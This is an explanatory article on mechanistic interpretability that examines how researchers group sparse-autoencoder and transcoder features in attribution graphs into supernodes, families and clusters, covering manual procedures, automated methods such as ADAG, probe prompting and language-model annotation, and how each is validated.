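# Grouping neural network features into supernodes, families and hierarchies

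## What does it mean to group features, and why do it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a trained neural network compute its outputs. When a researcher traces how a language model arrives at a single word, the trace usually runs through hundreds or thousands of units that each contribute a little, which is too many for a reader to take in as an explanation. Researchers therefore merge the units into groups, give each group a name such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and use the groups to explain the word. It is often hard to tell whether the groups follow divisions that exist in the network or only the needs of the person who drew them.

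### Neurons and features

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer in turn adds its output to this list. Attention layers move information between positions. The other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately. They consist of hidden units called neurons, each of which turns its inputs into a single number per position, its activation.

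Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated kinds of text, so a single neuron is often a poor unit of explanation. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a small example of why sharing can work. Two concepts, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) independently with a small probability p and otherwise absent (0), and both are stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder reads h = 1 as the first concept and h = −1 as the second. It fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same value as when both are absent. This happens with probability p², so if each concept appears once in a hundred inputs, the decoder fails once in ten thousand.

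Polysemantic neurons can also arise without any crowding. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two separate directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. In either case, a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, is a better place to look for a concept than a single neuron.

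A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for finding such directions. It is trained separately on the activations of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few active features. A feature here is one learned unit that should stand for one concept or role. The full set of features is the dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's size. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, without specifying what any feature should mean. Afterwards, a person or a language model labels each feature by reading the texts on which it activates most strongly.

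Researchers use an SAE to describe a layer's activations and a transcoder to describe its computation. A transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input using the same kind of sparse features, so the features can replace the layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. The feature activations at layer ℓ are a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ)), where x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there: ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ), where each D is a learned matrix.

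Researchers trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Such dictionaries are far from an exact replacement for the original model's computation. For an 18-layer research model, the largest dictionary reproduced the original's most likely next token on about half of a test set that excluded the easy cases.

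### Attribution graphs

With features in place of MLP neurons, a researcher can work out how much each active feature contributed to each later one on a given prompt. The method fixes the attention patterns, and the normalisation factors that rescale activations between layers, at their values on that prompt, so that one feature's effect on another's input is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all linear paths from s to t. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. These edges form an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features at their token positions, the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes that hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

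Such a graph covers only one prompt. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review written jointly by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories, compares it to an execution trace. The graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model does addition in general.

The graph also describes the replacement model, so researchers need to check its account of the original model by intervening on the original. They can ablate a unit, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average, or steer it by multiplying the activation or adding to it. They then look at what changes downstream. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". When they set the "Dallas"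 features to a negative multiple of their original value, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features were largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals.

Only some of this counts as confirmation. Ameisen and colleagues explain that with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next comes out right almost by construction. The informative effects are those further downstream, above all in the output.

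### The size of a real graph

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Attribution graphs are no easier to read for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the public work. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that the graph of one short factual prompt contains 600 to 5,000 features and takes an experienced person roughly two hours to read. Anthropic likewise reports a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words.

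Human readers cope with large graphs by leaving most features ungrouped, even after pruning. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) compare their automatic method with fifteen hand-annotated graphs. The annotators placed about 34 features per graph into six or seven groups, while a graph at the pruning level used in the comparison has around 585 features.

The large number of features comes partly from the tool used to find them. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to keep it legible. Ameisen and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of that amplification with one feature, whereas single-layer transcoders, or raw neurons, show many units in many layers doing the same work. Merging those units removes duplication that the choice of tool introduced.

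### Three relations under one word

Researchers may group units because the units play the same role on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked an 18-layer model to finish "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly supplied "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each for a different use of capitals or a different context. Only the initial D matters for an acronym, and all three features pushed the same later nodes in the same direction, so the researchers merged them into a supernode, which is a set of nodes in an attribution graph that the analyst labels and treats as one node. A supernode is specific to its prompt, so there would be reason to keep the same three features separate on a prompt where capitals mattered.

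Units can also belong together because each represents a narrower part of the same concept. The same team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller dictionary. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one fires instead. For instance, a feature for American cities may not fire on New York and Los Angeles. Grouping here means reassembling the general concept, either as a feature family (features related by meaning, direction or co-activation, often one general and several specific) or as levels of a hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn these levels during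 training, by requiring each of several nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself.

Neurons of the same type can do different jobs. Suppose one neuron activates when the result of an addition lies between 20 and 40, and another when it lies between 80 and 100. Both belong to one heuristic type, a class of arithmetic neurons that respond to the same kind of numerical pattern, in this case a range of results, but a model that used one in place of the other would get its sums wrong.

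This distinction determines what counts as evidence. If swapping two range neurons produces a wrong answer, they can still belong to the same type, but the same failure would be a serious objection to a proposed supernode. A gap in a general feature's activity is a defect if the feature is meant to cover a whole concept, but such gaps are expected among members of a type.

The same features can also be related in two of these ways at once. Ameisen and colleagues use supernodes partly as an ad hoc fix for feature splitting, and they acknowledge that merging features by hand probably loses information. Manual merging also makes generalisation hard to study, since different features in the same category may be active on different prompts.

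### Summary or claim

A grouping of features can be a summary for readers. A good summary gives them roughly correct expectations without losing too much detail, and two people may summarise the same graph differently without either being wrong. A grouping can also be a claim that its members function as one unit in the network, so that later computation depends on their joint value and hardly at all on which member supplied it. Two groupings that cut across each other at the same level of detail cannot both be true in this second sense.

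Most authors claim less than their diagrams suggest. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications" and treat the graphs as hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues describe the grouping step as "inherently somewhat subjective" and choose the grouping criterion to suit the mechanism they want to illustrate. Patel and colleagues see circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to automate the grouping step in *ADAG*. They note that it is unclear beforehand what properties a good supernode has, and they derive a list from the uses they envision.

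*Biology* finalized its labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, which rules out redrawing the groups to fit the results. But some other grouping might have passed the same tests just as well.

Another difficulty is that the features may misdescribe the network before anyone groups them. In the landscape review, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show separate lookup features for particular combinations of inputs. If the helix account is right, a group of lookup features is a set of fragments of one continuous shape. The review also describes models that predict a rhyme for "bent" with features promoting words in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as the true rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues do not know whether the model really combines such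 rough cues or whether feature splitting in the transcoder produced them.

Shi and colleagues offer a scale for sorting such claims. At the lowest levels, a feature's value is present in the activations, or a decoder of a stated kind can read it accurately. At the middle levels, a method has recovered the feature's direction, or a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing the model's behaviour. The top two levels require that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and that the account predicts results it was not fitted to. A claim that a group acts as one thing must meet these top levels, unless the group is meant only as a summary.

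### Four tests

If a group follows structure in the network, sorting features by independent criteria, such as the texts that activate them, their connections, or the directions they write in, should produce the same group. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering by direction and by connections and found no automated method that covered the groupings they needed. This is only weak evidence that the criteria disagree, because they judged the clusters by how well they served their own purposes.

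The groups should also recur in a new training run. Retraining the dictionary on the same network tests whether a group was an accident of the dictionary, while retraining the network from another random seed tests whether learning tends to produce the group at all. A neuron is called universal if networks retrained this way contain a neuron with closely matching activations. Good interpretability scores are no substitute for retraining. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random initialization scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

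Causal substitution is a stricter criterion. In an interchange intervention, the researcher gives a unit or group the activations it has on another input and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this when they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports treating each group as a unit, since one could replace the other. It does not show that the individual "Texas" features are interchangeable. To show that, researchers would need to exchange activity among those features while keeping the group's total the same, and find that the output doesn't change.

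Finally, the group should do better than a matched random control, which is a random set with the same number of units and the same distribution across layers. This control is needed because changing enough features strongly enough may alter an output whichever features they are. Birardi and Paulo replaced the groups for one US state with those for another in 2,450 ordered pairs, searching for the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair. The model gave the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random sets that went through the same search over strengths. This gap shows that the chosen features carry the concept. But the random sets came from outside every group related to the concept, so the comparison provides little evidence about where one group should end and the next begin.

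## How are features merged into supernodes by hand?

Much of the work with supernodes follows a manual procedure that Ameisen and colleagues set out in 2025. The analyst prunes the attribution graph, labels the remaining features, merges those that play the same role on the prompt, and draws a simplified graph of the merged groups. The analyst then suppresses whole groups in the original model and checks whether the effects match the simplified graph.

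Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the procedure, and anyone can now try it without programming on the website Neuronpedia. People had generated over 7,000 graphs on that site by August 2025, according to Lindsey and colleagues. The software computes and prunes the graph, but users still pick the nodes, group them and name the groups themselves.

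### Pruning and labelling

Pruning needs a measure of how much each node matters to the output, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so A² holds the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

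B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is its entry in B for each candidate output token, averaged with the tokens' probabilities as weights. The algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and then keeps the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Because the weights are absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses the answer ranks as high as one that promotes it.

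The researchers call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand. The choice matters for grouping because a feature just below the cut cannot join any supernode, even if it does the same job as the features above it. On one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% leaves 236 nodes, the default of 80% leaves 55, and 70% leaves 27.

The analyst labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it activates, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. The easiest features to label are input features, which respond to particular tokens and are common in early layers, and output features, which promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. Output features get labels of the form "say X". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

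Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong, though. When the team checked its arithmetic features against every two-digit addition, it found numerous mistakes in the labels it had written from example texts alone. For instance, it had labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when the feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The second kind of feature feeds the first, so an analyst who grouped by label would have merged them and lost a step of the calculation. Features that respond to ordinary text can't be checked this completely, and the team expects its labels there to be worse.

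### Merging the features of the acronym graph

On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model produces "DAG" as a single token. The simplified graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. Features active on "Digital" feed "say D_" features, where the underscore stands for unspecified letters. Features active on "Analytics" feed a "say _A" feature, and "Group" has a similar path for the last letter. The first two paths meet in "say DA_" features, and "say DAG" features then promote the final token. Two other groups, "in an acronym" and "in an N at the start of an acronym", also promote it. "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it works mainly by directing attention, which their method holds fixed and so doesn't explain.

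The three "Digital" features are grouped because they drive the same later nodes, and the "say D_" features because of the tokens they promote. In general, Ameisen and colleagues merge features that activate in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar connections, depending on which similarity matters for their claim about the mechanism. The automatic clustering they tried was not sufficient, probably because it applies one standard of similarity to the whole graph, while the researchers' standard changes from one group to the next.

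The researchers have two loose rules. They "generally want" members of a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. These rules can exclude groups that look sensible by meaning. In the team's graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "say a sport" features promote "basketball", "football" and other sports, while features specific to basketball promote "basketball" and suppress "football". An analyst might want to put all of these features into one "sport" group, but their opposite effects on "football" would break the second rule.

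Each node is a feature at one token position, so the same feature can appear several times in a graph, and the analyst has to decide whether to group its appearances. Hanna and colleagues studied how Gemma-2-2B names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their "Texas" supernode has six nodes, in layers 4 to 20, all on the token "Dallas". One of the six features is active again on the next token, "is", and they kept that node in the graph but outside the group. But in their graph for a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, they put both appearances of one feature into the same "basketball" supernode. Either choice may be right, since a feature can serve different purposes at different positions, but there is no stated rule for choosing between them.

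### Drawing the simplified graph

Once the groups are fixed, the arrows between them follow from a formula. For a source supernode S and a target supernode T, the weight of the arrow is

w(S→T) = [Σₜ e(t) · Σₛ A′(t, s)] / Σₜ e(t),

where t runs over the members of T and s over the members of S. A′(t, s) is the normalised weight of the edge from s to t, and e(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside T.

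Suppose T has two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60% of it from S. The second gets 80% of its input from the first member, 10% from S and 10% from elsewhere, so its e(t) is 0.2. The arrow's weight is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 0.52, compared with 0.35 for a plain average. The formula gives little weight to a member that gets most of its input from other members, which is reasonable if the group is one step of the computation. But if the second member changes the signal instead of just passing it on, the drawing does not show this, because it leaves out edges inside a supernode.

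The drawing also leaves out many nodes that the model needs. Ameisen and colleagues often drop those they consider "boring", such as features that mark the prompt as a maths problem. They therefore chose not to measure whether the simplified graph is sufficient to produce the answer.

### Suppressing whole supernodes

To test the acronym graph, the researchers set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original activation. They then measured the change in the output and the total activation of each of the other supernodes as a fraction of its original value.

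Each feature writes to many layers, so to reverse a supernode's features, the researchers choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what the MLPs in that range would output with the features reversed. They fix the outputs at those values and let the model run normally from the end of the range, except that they also hold its attention patterns fixed. Features beyond the range can respond to the change, but knock-on effects within the range are lost. For each supernode, they report the range that suppressed the answer most.

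Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for that word's initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features, as expected of a step that combines two letters.

Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at this strength had only a minor effect on the answer. The researchers attribute this partly to the size of the groups, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. "Say _A" also affects the answer only indirectly, through "say DA_". When they increased the strength fivefold, suppressing "say _A" did affect the answer. Group size is a plausible explanation, but it means that a test's result depends on how many features the analyst put into the group, so a weak effect could mean either that the group is unimportant or that it is small.

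To change a prediction meaningfully, the researchers often had to do more than set features to zero. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanism incompletely, even when they have identified a feature's role correctly. If so, a supernode is often only part of the component its label describes, and the rest keeps working while the supernode is off.

### A more doubtful group

The Michael Jordan prompt required more judgement. The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% probability. The simplified graph has two main paths. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other starts from a supernode labelled "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" and runs through features related to basketball.

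That supernode contains features sensitive to the name "Michael", a layer-1 feature that already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that respond to Michael Jordan and to unrelated things. One of the polysemantic features activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues include such features when the features share a facet relevant to the prompt.

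This seems defensible for a single prompt. The word "synergy" does not occur in the prompt, so anything the synergy feature contributes there is due to Michael Jordan. But the same group would be partly active on a business text about synergy, where its label would be wrong. The features for "Michael" and for other celebrities may well have a different function from the feature that recognises the full name, because neither a first name nor fame is enough to identify basketball. The researchers write that "a complex set of mechanisms" seems to supply information about Jordan at this position, but they put all of it into one supernode.

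Their intervention supports the division into two paths. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer and a comparatively small effect on the other group. We learn little about the mixture from it, because the researchers suppressed the whole group at once. They would have to suppress the members separately to find out which ones supply the link to basketball.

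After seeing how finely the arithmetic features divide the work, the researchers wrote that they are probably doing this kind of lumping with ordinary language too, grouping features that have specialised roles at different depths under broad headings such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request".

### Why one job needs many features

Ameisen and colleagues often find many features with similar roles in one graph. They conclude that an individual feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to a component of the mechanism, so they group features into supernodes to capture the component more completely.

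One possible explanation they offer is feature splitting, as with the missing "during" feature. Another is that several layers may cooperate on a single step, which they call cross-layer superposition. In the extreme case, the layers repeatedly amplify the same signal.

Which explanation is right affects how much merging loses. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with single-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, while in the cross-layer version only those in layer 1 remain. If the features on the path merely boost the signal, merging them loses nothing of interest.

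The same graph contains a pattern that merging would distort. "Copenhagen" features activate a "Denmark" feature, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this chain, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred tool is unfaithful here if the model works this way. If an analyst merged the features by hand into one "Copenhagen" group and one "Denmark" group, the drawing would show two boxes with arrows in both directions, although no edge in the underlying graph runs backwards. The order of the interaction would be lost.

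### Could any story be made to fit?

Analysts choose the criterion for merging after seeing the graph, so a sceptic can object that they could build groups to suit almost any account of the computation. Dozens of nodes can be grouped in an enormous number of ways, and an analyst can justify many of these groupings by pointing to similar contexts, output effects or connections. The analyst can also leave nodes out.

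The usual reply is that interventions can test a grouping. A label such as "Texas" implies how the output should change when the group is suppressed, and the actual output may differ. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, gives an example from Neuronpedia. When he suppressed the "capital" supernode on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed the "Texas" supernode, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Each intervention removed one part of the question and left the other. Groups drawn to fit an arbitrary story would be unlikely to produce such different and appropriate changes. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof.

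Interventions are weaker evidence for a grouping than they seem, because the analyst also chooses how to intervene. Hanna and colleagues changed Gemma's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by multiplying the "Texas" features by −4 and a set of "California" features by 10, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Sacramento" reached 30%, and that of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%. Others use different strengths and layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse, because they typically perturb several features at once, check only the direction of the effects, and use the layer where the effects are largest.

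Even so, I think the reply succeeds on one point and fails on another.

Choosing the layer with the largest effect on the answer exaggerates that effect, but it does not determine which other groups weaken. When suppressing "Michael Jordan" leaves "sport" mostly intact, that is evidence that the two should be separate. Tests on whole groups provide much less evidence about which features belong in each group. If an analyst moved one of the six "say D_" features into another group, or split the six into two groups, the measured totals might change only slightly, and the explanation would still hold.

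### Do different analysts draw the same groups?

If groups follow divisions in the network, analysts working separately should tend to find the same groups. Ameisen and colleagues say the coherence of their supernodes deserves evaluation, but they did not try to quantify it and left readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. Neither Hanna and colleagues nor Lin reports an experiment in which several people grouped the same graph independently, so these works give no figure for how much annotators agree.

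The two published graphs about Michael Jordan show what a disagreement between analysts might look like. In the English graph, the features that recognise Jordan form one supernode and the basketball features form others. In the Spanish graph, the "basketball" supernode includes nodes on the token "Jordan", from as early as layer 1, and nodes on the last word of the prompt. The graphs come from different models and different transcoders, so the difference may come from the networks rather than from the analysts' choices.

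A proper test would give several people the same pruned graph, then separately compare which nodes they include and how they divide the nodes they all include. Most of the disagreement could be about which nodes to include, since the annotators in the comparison by Patel and colleagues left most features ungrouped. Even if people agreed on both, the groups might not be real, because analysts who read the same example texts can make the same mistake. This could easily have happened with the feature that looked like "any sum ending in 5".

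## Can the merging be automated?

To automate the merging, researchers have to choose a standard of similarity before they look at a graph, which removes some of the freedom that makes hand-drawn supernodes hard to assess. Between November 2025 and August 2026, researchers published three such methods. *ADAG* groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and promote the same outputs. Birardi and Paulo group features that fire on the same words across a set of test prompts. Patel and colleagues have a language model group features using written descriptions of them. All three produce groups that a reader can follow, but there is much less evidence that the groups match divisions in the network.

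### Comparing inputs and outputs

*ADAG* mostly studies MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, although its clustering would work on transcoder features too. For each prompt, it keeps the neurons that contribute most to the logits of the five most likely next tokens. A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability.

Each remaining neuron gets two profiles. The input profile estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each prompt token. The output profile estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each candidate output token. Both estimates use gradients through the network, so they include effects that pass through other neurons. The example texts and directly promoted tokens that human annotators rely on can miss these indirect effects. In a random sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens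 explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons on one prompt, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles, a, and of their output profiles, b. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers in the same proportions, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for exact opposites. The method sets negative values to zero, takes the harmonic mean of a and b, and averages over the n prompts in which both neurons survived pruning:

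S = (1/n) Σ 2ab / (a + b).

Suppose three neurons have the following profiles on the Dallas prompt.

| Neuron | Input from "capital", "state", "Dallas" | Effect on "Austin", "Texas" |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Q | 0, 2, 1 | 3, 4 |
| R | 0, 1, 2 | −3, 4 |

For P and Q, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, so the harmonic mean is 0.96 / 1.4, or about 0.69. P and R have identical inputs, so a is 1, but R suppresses "Austin" and b is −0.6. The method sets b to zero, which makes the harmonic mean zero. A plain average of 1 and −0.6 would be 0.2, so P and R would still count as slightly similar. But averaging over prompts weakens this safeguard. If P and R had a similarity of 0.8 on a second prompt, their overall similarity would be 0.4.

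The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as points joined by links, with the similarities as link strengths. It looks for k groups with weak links between them relative to each group's total link strength. The algorithm builds the matrix L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), where S now holds all the pairwise similarities, I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's summed similarities. It takes the eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues and uses their entries as coordinates for the neurons. The k-means algorithm then sorts the neurons into k clusters of nearby points. The researchers choose k by hand and used 64 for a set of questions about state capitals.

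The method puts every neuron in a cluster, whereas human annotators leave most features ungrouped. The profiles also leave out a neuron's layer and its connections to particular other neurons. Neurons that recognise "Dallas" and neurons that represent Texas both depend on the token "Dallas", and both can promote "Austin", so the method may merge two successive steps of the computation. One of the 64 clusters is labelled "Dallas Texas", while a hand-made grouping for the same model keeps "Dallas" and "Texas" separate.

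### How distinct are the clusters?

*ADAG* uses the silhouette score to measure how well its clusters are separated. For each neuron, let d be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and e its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The neuron's silhouette is (e − d) divided by the larger of d and e. A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated, a score near 0 means the neuron lies on a boundary, and a negative score means the neuron is closer to another cluster than to its own.

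With the harmonic mean, the average silhouette is 0.07 for 16 clusters and 0.19 for 64. A neuron that scores 0.19 is 19% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Simpler methods that join the two profiles into one list score between −0.18 and 0.02 at 64 clusters. The highest score in the comparison is 0.27, from a variant of spectral clustering that uses a plain average of the two similarities and omits the normalisation by D. Noise in the gradient estimates could blur real boundaries, but these scores give little reason to think that the neurons fall into sharply separate groups. The comparison covers only 16 and 64 clusters, so it can't show whether another number would fit much better.

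The paper prefers the harmonic mean, despite the variant's higher silhouette, because the harmonic mean produces clusters that are more even in size and almost never mix neurons with opposite effects. At 64 clusters, 0.0% of within-cluster pairs have opposed effects on every output, compared with 5.2% for the variant. This is a sensible choice for steering, since opposed neurons would cancel each other's effects. The preference for even sizes is for convenience, because a graph with one dominant cluster is less useful to read. If the network really had one large component and many small ones, preferring even sizes would count against the correct grouping.

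Ablation gives better evidence that some of the clusters matter. On the Dallas prompt, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The researchers set each of 25 clusters to zero in turn, and 22 of these ablations left "Austin" between 94% and 99%. When they ablated "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%.

Turning off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" had a consistent effect across prompts. The model's top answer was then "Texas" on the Dallas prompt, "California" on the prompt whose answer is Sacramento, and "Georgia" on the prompt whose answer is Atlanta. This suggests that the cluster helps turn a state into its capital, although the model also tended to answer "Georgia" on the Atlanta prompt when other clusters were off.

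The clusters for individual states are less consistent. Ablating "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points below its level after most other ablations. The model must be getting much of its information about California from somewhere else, perhaps from neurons in other clusters or neurons that the method had pruned. *ADAG* doesn't compare these ablations with random sets of neurons of the same size, so it is hard to tell how unusual the large effects are.

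### Sorting features by their responses to varied prompts

Birardi and Paulo point out that a feature's activity on one prompt is ambiguous. A feature that fires on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt may respond to that word or prepare the model to output whatever comes next. Their method, probe prompting, measures the feature's activity on several related prompts to find out which.

First, the method keeps the features that account for 95% of the total influence on the output. A language model then picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short probes around them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The method records where each feature fires most strongly in each probe and how widely its activity spreads. It also separates content words from function words, using a fixed list of 87 of the latter, such as "is",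 "the" and "of".

Threshold rules then assign each feature to one of four roles. The method applies the rules in this order and stops at the first match:

- A dictionary feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes and has no other peak word.
- A "say X" feature peaks on function words, much more strongly than on content words, and is in layer 7 or later.
- A relationship feature has activity that spreads over much of the prompt.
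- A concept feature peaks on several related content words. This rule is loose and also takes in most features in the first few layers that the earlier rules missed.

Finally, the method names the features and merges those with the same role and name. It names a dictionary or concept feature after the word on which the feature fires most strongly. It names a "say X" feature after the content word that the feature seems to promote, searching up to seven tokens away. For example, one layer-20 feature fires weakly on "is" in the Dallas prompt. In the probes it fires on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital", so it joins the "say capital" group.

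Anyone can trace a feature's group back to a rule, which is harder with spectral clustering. The rules also build in assumptions about the network. No feature in layers 0 to 6 can count as a "say X" feature, whatever it does. On a French prompt about antonyms, the English word list produced incoherent results until the researchers added French function words.

Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the four roles correspond to natural clusters, using about 8,000 features from four kinds of factual question. Shifting any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so few features lie close to a boundary. But when they clustered the measurements behind the rules without using the rules, three methods suggested 8, 10 and 13 groups instead of four. For example, the dictionary features split into two separate regions.

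Agreement between the rules and the clusters was moderate. The researchers measured it with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The index was 0.51 with four clusters and 0.62 with about ten. With four clusters, it fell to 0.35 on questions about US states and 0.24 on questions about paintings. Some agreement was to be expected because the rules and the clustering use the same measurements. The researchers conclude that the four roles are a deliberate simplification of a finer geometry. The clustering methods also give different results for how fine that geometry is, so the data don't indicate a single correct number of roles.

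### Letting a language model group descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, reads five texts that activate a feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a short description. The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, leaves them ungrouped, or occasionally creates a new group.
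3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

The instructions tell the model to keep "Texas" and "say Texas" features separate, to leave grammatical features ungrouped, and to choose a level of detail that would explain the output. On the Dallas prompt, it may merge features for neighbouring states but keep Texas separate.

Similarity here is whatever the language model infers from the feature descriptions and its instructions. Its input includes the original prompt and the network's three most likely next tokens, but not a feature's layer, token position or connections to other features. It is instructed to produce a cohesive graph that highlights the prompt's main meaning. Merging therefore still involves much of the judgement a human annotator would use, but a language model now makes those judgements under written instructions.

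The method costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one, which makes it practical to search many graphs for interesting cases. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another language model rate them, and then read the ten most promising. They found two of the ten interesting.

In one of these, Gemma-2-2B completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contains groups about rivers although the prompt never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead. The river features may instead help predict "Fork" itself, because "North Fork" is a common river name. Only an intervention could distinguish between these explanations.

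### What do the detection scores measure?

Patel and colleagues tested their groups against those in the fifteen hand-annotated graphs. For each group, a language model wrote a summary from its members' descriptions. In the feature detection test, a language model read the summary and ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one from the group. In the text detection test, it read ten texts and had to pick the five that activated features in the group.

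| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
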